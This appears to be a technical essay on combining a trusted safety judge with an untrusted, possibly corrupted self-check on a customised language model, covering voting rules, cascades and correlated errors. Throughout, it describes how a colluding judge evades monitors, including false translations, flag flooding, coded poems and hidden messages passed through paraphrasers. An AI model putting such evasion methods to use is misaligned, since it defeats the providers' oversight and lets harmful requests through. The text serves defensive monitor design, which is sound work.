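Suppose the software company's customised model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A trusted judge, whose training the customer could not influence, detects 80% of the harmful requests. The self-check detects 90% if nobody has corrupted it. These detection rates are close to those *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* reports for one ordinary-looking encoding. Each judge also flags 1% of the harmless requests. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one judge doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

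### Blocking if either judge flags, or only if both do

If the provider blocks a request whenever either judge flags it, a harmful request gets through only when both judges miss it. This happens to 20% × 10% = 2% of harmful requests, so the provider catches 98 of the 100. The provider also blocks a harmless request whenever either judge flags it, which produces about 1,990 false alarms.

If the provider blocks a request only when both judges flag it, it catches 72 of the 100 harmful requests (80% × 90% = 72%), with about 10 false alarms. About 88% of the requests it blocks are harmful, compared with 5% when it blocks any request that either judge flags. A provider that worries about annoying honest users might prefer to require both flags.

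Now suppose a hostile customer has trained the self-check to pass all their harmful requests. The either-flags rule still catches the 80 that the trusted judge detects. The both-must-flag rule catches none, because one judge's approval is enough to let a request through.

| Rule | Honest self-check | Colluding self-check | Self-check that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted judge alone | 80 caught, 1,000 false alarms | 80 caught, 1,000 false alarms | 80 caught, 1,000 false alarms |
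| Self-check alone | 90 caught, 1,000 false alarms | 0 caught, 1,000 false alarms | 100 caught, 99,900 false alarms |
| Block if either flags | 98 caught, 1,990 false alarms | 80 caught, 1,990 false alarms | 100 caught, 99,900 false alarms |
| Block only if both flag | 72 caught, 10 false alarms | 0 caught, 10 false alarms | 80 caught, 1,000 false alarms |

### Why an untrusted judge may only add suspicion

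Suppose the provider wants a guarantee that adding the self-check will never make it catch fewer harmful requests than the trusted judge would catch alone. Two judges can produce four pairs of verdicts, and the guarantee settles most of the decisions:

| Trusted judge | Self-check | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Block |
| Flags | Allows | Block, because a colluding self-check allows harmful requests |
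| Allows | Flags | The provider can choose |
| Allows | Allows | Allow, because blocking here would stop almost all traffic |

If the provider chooses "allow" in the third row, the self-check has no effect. If it chooses "block", the result is the either-flags rule. The either-flags rule is therefore the only rule for two verdicts that uses the self-check and keeps the guarantee. It lets an untrusted judge block an input, but not clear one that the trusted judge has flagged.

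*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) applies a similar principle from computer security to systems built around a language model. A result that draws on several sources gets the trust level of the least trusted one, so adding a more trusted source cannot raise it. Shkolnikov leaves the model outside the trusted part of the system, so that a supplier who has trained it to evade the controls cannot use it to authorise an action.

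Applied strictly, this principle would make the self-check's flags as untrustworthy as its approvals. The provider can still act on the flags because a wrong flag mostly inconveniences the customer who shaped the judge, while a wrong approval could help that customer harm someone else.

The rule adds many false alarms even when the self-check is honest. Adding the self-check to the trusted judge catches 18 more harmful requests but raises about 990 more false alarms, or 55 for each extra catch, compared with about 12 per catch for the trusted judge alone. The provider could raise both judges' thresholds to bring total false alarms back to 1,000. But if this lowered the trusted judge's detection rate to 75%, a colluding self-check would leave the provider with 75 catches instead of 80. To keep full protection against collusion, the provider should raise only the self-check's threshold.

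The rule also wastes some of what the customised model has learned. If the trusted judge misreads the company's jargon and blocks a harmless ticket, the rule does not allow the self-check to overturn the block. A glossary could help the trusted judge instead. A hostile customer could put false definitions in it, but a person at the provider can read and question those definitions, which is not possible with a verdict of "safe" that comes without an explanation.

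A sabotaged self-check can cause far more false alarms. If it flagged half of the harmless requests, the either-flags rule would block about 50,450 of them. The provider could investigate whenever the self-check flags more than a set share of a day's traffic, such as 5%. If the provider's only response was to ignore the self-check from then on, a hostile customer could disable it by triggering a flood of flags, then send requests in an encoding that the trusted judge can't read. Suspending the customised model during the investigation prevents this, but it would also let an outsider who poisoned an honest company's data take that company's service offline.

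### Averaging the scores

Judges often give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, and averaging the scores lets moderate suspicion from both judges count towards the decision. Suppose the provider blocks requests that score above 0.5. If the trusted judge gives a request 0.45 and an honest self-check gives it 0.80, the average is 0.625 and the provider blocks it, although the trusted judge alone would have let it through.

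Averaging the two scores also lets the self-check lower a request's overall suspicion score. If the trusted judge gives a request a suspicion score of 0.90 and a colluding self-check gives it 0, the average is 0.45 and the request gets through.

Many systems average log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the scores p. This gives a colluding judge more power, because log-odds have no lower limit. A score of 0.90 has log-odds of about 2.2 and a score of 0.001 has log-odds of about −6.9. Their average is about −2.4, which corresponds to a score of 0.09.

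The provider can keep the benefit of averaging and still follow the rule by using

final score = max(t, (t + s) / 2),

where t is the trusted judge's score and s is the self-check's. The request with scores of 0.45 and 0.80 still gets 0.625. A colluding self-check can no longer pull the final score below t, so the request that the trusted judge scored at 0.90 stays blocked.

Weighting each judge by its accuracy on past tests would not solve the problem, because a judge that colludes only under a hidden condition can score very well on an ordinary test and so receive a large weight.

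### Cascades

A cascade saves computation by giving most requests only a quick check. The first judge, which needs little computation, reads every request and passes doubtful ones to a stronger judge that needs more. Since a flag from the first judge leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the provider can set its threshold low. Suppose the first judge passes on 95 of the 100 harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones, and the trusted judge from the example then decides. If the two judges' errors are independent, the trusted judge reads about 5,090 requests instead of 100,000, and the cascade catches 76 harmful requests with about 50 false alarms.

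Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations throughout every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the final score is

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier),

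where each z is a score on the log-odds scale. Anthropic ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic for a month. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. For 100,000 requests, that is about 5,500 second looks and 50 refusals. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a single classifier on everything, although more efficient software and newer models account for part of the saving. In about 198,000 attempts to defeat it, testers found one attack that the researchers counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

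Anthropic trained the probe, the classifier and the model that the probe reads. On a customised model, the probe would be only partly trusted. If the customer's training lowered the probe's score on certain requests, those requests would never reach the classifier. Even if one did, the probe would have more than half of the weight in the final score.

The simple cascade in the example has the same weakness as the both-must-flag rule, because it blocks a request only if the first judge escalates it and the second flags it. A colluding self-check can therefore let harmful requests through in either position. If it comes first, it can keep them from reaching the trusted judge, and if it comes second, it can clear whatever the trusted judge escalated.

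A safer cascade uses the self-check only to send extra requests for review. In the worked example, the self-check flags 18 harmful requests and about 990 harmless ones that the trusted judge allowed. Suppose a stronger trusted judge reviews these, recognises 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The provider then catches 96 harmful requests with about 1,010 false alarms, compared with 98 and 1,990 under the either-flags rule. This keeps the guarantee, because only a trusted judge can clear a flagged request. However, the stronger judge has to be able to read the requests. If it sees only a harmless poem and clears a harmful message, the provider loses the only useful warning it had.

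### How often judges miss the same requests

The calculations so far assume that the two judges' errors are independent. In the example, the trusted judge misses 20 of the 100 harmful requests and the self-check misses 10, so under independence the expected number that both miss is 2. The actual number can be anywhere from 0, if they never miss the same request, to 10, if the trusted judge misses every request that the self-check misses. The either-flags rule can therefore catch anywhere from 90 to all 100 of the harmful requests.

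Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula that connects the number of joint misses to the correlation between the judges' misses:

J = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

J is the share of harmful requests that both judges miss, p₁ and p₂ are their separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if their errors are independent. With miss rates of 20% and 10%, the formula becomes J = 0.02 + 0.12ρ. At a correlation of 0.43, both judges miss about 7 in 100 harmful requests, so the either-flags rule catches about 93, compared with 98 if their errors were independent.

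Correlation affects false alarms too. If the two judges' false alarms also had a correlation of 0.43, the either-flags rule would raise about 1,560 instead of 1,990. The both-must-flag rule would raise about 435 instead of 10, which would remove most of the reason to use it.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often judges that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action miss the same actions. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of them. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would get past both models, but 5.2% did. Yang also tested a fixed set of 174 text patterns, which missed 13.4% on its own. Only 1.3% of the actions got past both the patterns and one of the language models, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

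Other studies have measured correlated errors on different tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. The last column below applies each correlation to the worked example.

| Judges compared | Study | Correlation between errors | Joint misses in the example |
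|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a language model | Yang | 0.01 (median) | 2 |
| One frontier model and one smaller open model | Hossain, Yousefi and Lim | 0.07 | 3 |
| Two copies of Qwen trained with different random seeds | Hossain, Yousefi and Lim | 0.36–0.39 | 6–7 |
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 7 |
| Pairs of language models | Yang | 0.43 (median) | 7 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain, Yousefi and Lim | 0.56 | 9 |

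Judges from different companies still make correlated errors. In Yang's test, pairs from different companies were barely more independent than pairs from the same one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

More capable models also seem to share more errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Some of the correlation may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good judges are marked wrong for answering it correctly, and such questions would make up a larger share of the errors for judges that make few other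 mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. Such agreement was more common between accurate models and between models from the same company. On another set, it was also more common between models with the same base architecture. These figures cannot be used in the formula for joint misses, because two judges that both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly always give the same answer. The evidence on model families is also mixed, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found more correlation within families than between them on one dataset but not on another.

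A frontier model and a small open model make a more independent pair, but only because the small model makes many mistakes that the frontier model doesn't. The open models chose the right answer about two-thirds of the time. On one dataset, a panel of six frontier and five open models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies by themselves.

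Adding more judges brings diminishing returns. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, Kohli uses

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. More sophisticated ways of combining their votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

The provider should therefore use labelled examples to measure how many harmful requests both judges miss, instead of estimating the number from their separate scores. Yang found that adding rules to the set of text patterns reduced its misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that groups of three language models had missed. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from separate measurements that a stack of seven safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Their formula also requires both judges to read the same input, so it does not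 apply when one safeguard rewrites the prompt before the next one reads it.

If the self-check colludes, the correlation between the two judges' honest errors matters much less, because the either-flags rule then catches exactly what the trusted judge catches alone. The trusted judge's detection rate then matters most, and it varies with the kind of attack. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, a safety classifier reduced the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but another kind of attack got past it 19% of the time. A hostile customer can look for requests that the trusted judge tends to miss, so the 80 catches in the example are an estimate for ordinary harmful requests and could be fewer under attack.

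### Switching the adapter off

If the provider customises models with adapters, it already has a trusted judge for each of them, the base model. It can ask the model twice whether a request is harmful, once with the adapter on and once with it off, and block the request if either answer is yes.

The base model and the customised model probably share many errors, because they start from the same weights and a small adapter may change few verdicts on ordinary requests. The two copies of Qwen in the table had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, even though each copy had been further trained separately. The base model may therefore add little to an honest self-check. It is more valuable as a safeguard against a corrupted one, because shared errors do not reduce what the base model catches on its own.

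The two verdicts can disagree for innocent reasons. If the base model flags a request and the customised model allows it, the request may contain company jargon, or the customer may have trained the customised model to allow it. The provider has to block it in both cases. If only the customised model flags the request, the request may contain something that the base model could not interpret, or the customer's training may have made the customised model too strict.

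The base model's main weakness is that it may be unable to read a private encoding. A stronger model from another family might work out some codes that the base model can't, and would share fewer of its errors. A provider that can afford both could block a request if any of the three judges flags it.

### Translating for a trusted judge

The provider could use the customised model only to translate an encoded request into plain English, then give the translation to a trusted judge to assess. This works well when the customer is honest, because the customised model can read the encoding and the trusted judge is better placed to apply the provider's rules.

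A corrupted model can still lie, for example by translating a request for poison as a request for bread. The trusted judge would then approve the request because the translation is harmless. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers a similar arrangement for AI reasoning that people cannot read. It lists distinguishing faithful translations from plausible but inaccurate ones as an open problem. It also discusses using a separate translation model, which would make it harder for the first model to hide anything. For a private encoding, though, a separate translator may have only the customer's own data to learn from.

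A translation is still easier to check than a verdict, because it gives a meaning for every part of the message. For example, some encodings in the CIFR benchmark replace each letter with another according to a fixed table. In such an encoding, "kxmqxd" could stand for "poison", because the second and fifth letters are the same in each word, but not for "butter", which has a double letter where "kxmqxd" has two different ones. Each translated message also reveals more of the table, so a model that deliberately mistranslates one message risks contradicting itself in the next.

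Once the provider has worked out the table, it can decode messages with ordinary software and no longer needs the customised model to translate them. *DecipherGuard* (2025) does this for known codes. It recognises encodings such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as text, and reverses them before a safety classifier judges the message.

One way to check the English is to translate it back into the code and compare the result with the original, but this can hide errors. Oksanen (2026) studied this problem in *INVAR-Agri*, using manuals for farm machinery. Oksanen planted errors in translated manuals, such as replacing "must" with "should", and had a small language model translate them back into English. Fine-tuning the model on the manufacturer's other manuals raised its translation scores, but its translations then hid many errors that had been visible before. The model had probably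 learned what such manuals normally contain and wrote that instead. Oksanen also trained another copy of the model to compare the two versions and report differences. This copy detected most of the planted errors but raised many false alarms on real translations.

Nobody had attacked Oksanen's model. A customised model trained on thousands of support tickets might similarly turn a strange request into an ordinary ticket by accident. If the customer is hostile and the same model translates in both directions, the model could also give a false translation and then reverse it. The provider can make this harder by using a new conversation for the second step, so that the model sees only the English. The model would then need a clue in the wording about bread to reproduce the original request for poison. A trusted model could paraphrase the English first to remove such clues. The *Roadmap* cites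 an experiment in which models were successfully trained to pass hidden messages through a paraphraser, so this precaution is not foolproof.

The comparison also works only for codes with one correct way to write each message. In one of CIFR's ordinary-looking encodings, the last word of each line of a poem spells out the message. Many poems can carry the same message, so even an honest translation would come back as a different poem.

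The provider could try to recover a second translation from the model's internal activity. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) trained a model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The researchers recovered much of the reasoning from the model's internal activity without using the cipher. If this method worked on a customer's requests, the provider could compare its result with the translation the model gave. However, ROT-13 is simple and widely known, and the experiment decoded the model's own writing rather than a user's messages.

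The provider can also reduce the benefit of lying by giving the model only the English translation to answer, never the original. If the model has translated a request for poison as a request for bread, the customer gets a recipe for bread. A hostile customer could try to train the model to treat an oddly worded request for bread as a request for poison, so a trusted paraphrase is useful here too. An honest customer would lose any detail that the translation or paraphrase left out.

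A false translation is hardest to catch when it is also a reasonable reading of the text. If the customer sends a poem about the sea with a coded message in its last words, the model can report that the user has written a poem about the sea and would like another verse. A trusted judge that doesn't know the code has no reason to doubt this translation.

### Sending disagreements to a person

The provider could accept the judges' verdict when they agree and send the request to a human reviewer when they disagree. In the worked example with independent errors and an honest self-check, the judges disagree on 26 harmful requests and about 1,980 harmless ones. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the provider catches 98 harmful requests with 10 false alarms. At three minutes each, the reviews would take about 100 hours.

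If the self-check colludes, the two judges disagree on all 80 harmful requests that the trusted judge flags. The provider still catches these requests if it holds each one until a reviewer has decided. If the self-check instead flags everything, about 98,900 requests go to review, which is more than the reviewers can handle. If the provider then let waiting requests through, the customer would have a way around the check.

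Real reviewers make mistakes, and some providers may not have enough reviewers. These problems can distort a provider's measurements of its judges. One of Yang's judges recommended a human review for 47 of the 560 actions that it should have blocked. That judge missed 1.4% of the actions if a recommendation counts as a catch, which made it the most accurate of the four, but 9.8% if it counts as a miss, about the same as an ordinary judge. Changing the definition reversed five of Yang's conclusions. A provider should count a recommendation for review as a catch only if somebody will actually review the action in time.

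Reviewing only disagreements also misses errors that both judges make. Kohli's nine judges were wrong about 9% of the time when they all agreed, whereas independent judges with similar accuracy would almost never be wrong when unanimous. The provider should therefore also have a person check a random sample of the requests that both judges allowed.

A human reviewer is no better than the trusted judge at reading a private encoding, and may depend on the customised model to translate it. The provider can ask the customer to explain the message, but a hostile customer may lie. If nobody can confirm what the message means, the provider must keep it blocked to preserve the guarantee.

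### Requests only the corrupted judge can read

Suppose a hostile customer sends 100 harmful requests in an encoding that looks like ordinary poetry. The trusted judge sees harmless poems and allows them. The self-check can read the messages but colludes, so it allows them too. Both judges also allow the company's harmless requests. A rule that uses only these verdicts must therefore either allow both groups of requests or block both.

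Averaging the judges' scores cannot separate the groups if each judge also gives them the same scores. A cascade does not pass the requests on to the next judge, and a reviewer who sees only disagreements never sees them. Adding more trusted judges helps only if at least one of them can read the encoding.

For scrambled text, the provider can let the trusted judge return a third verdict, "unreadable", and block the messages that get it. This would also block an honest customer's harmless codes unless the customer gave the provider a way to decode them. It would not stop the poems, because the judge can read them and has no sign that they carry a hidden meaning. To catch the poems, the provider needs evidence beyond the judges' verdicts, such as the training data or the model's activations.

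Judging requests one at a time can also miss harm that is visible only across many of them. *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) describes a related limitation of defences that examine each item separately.
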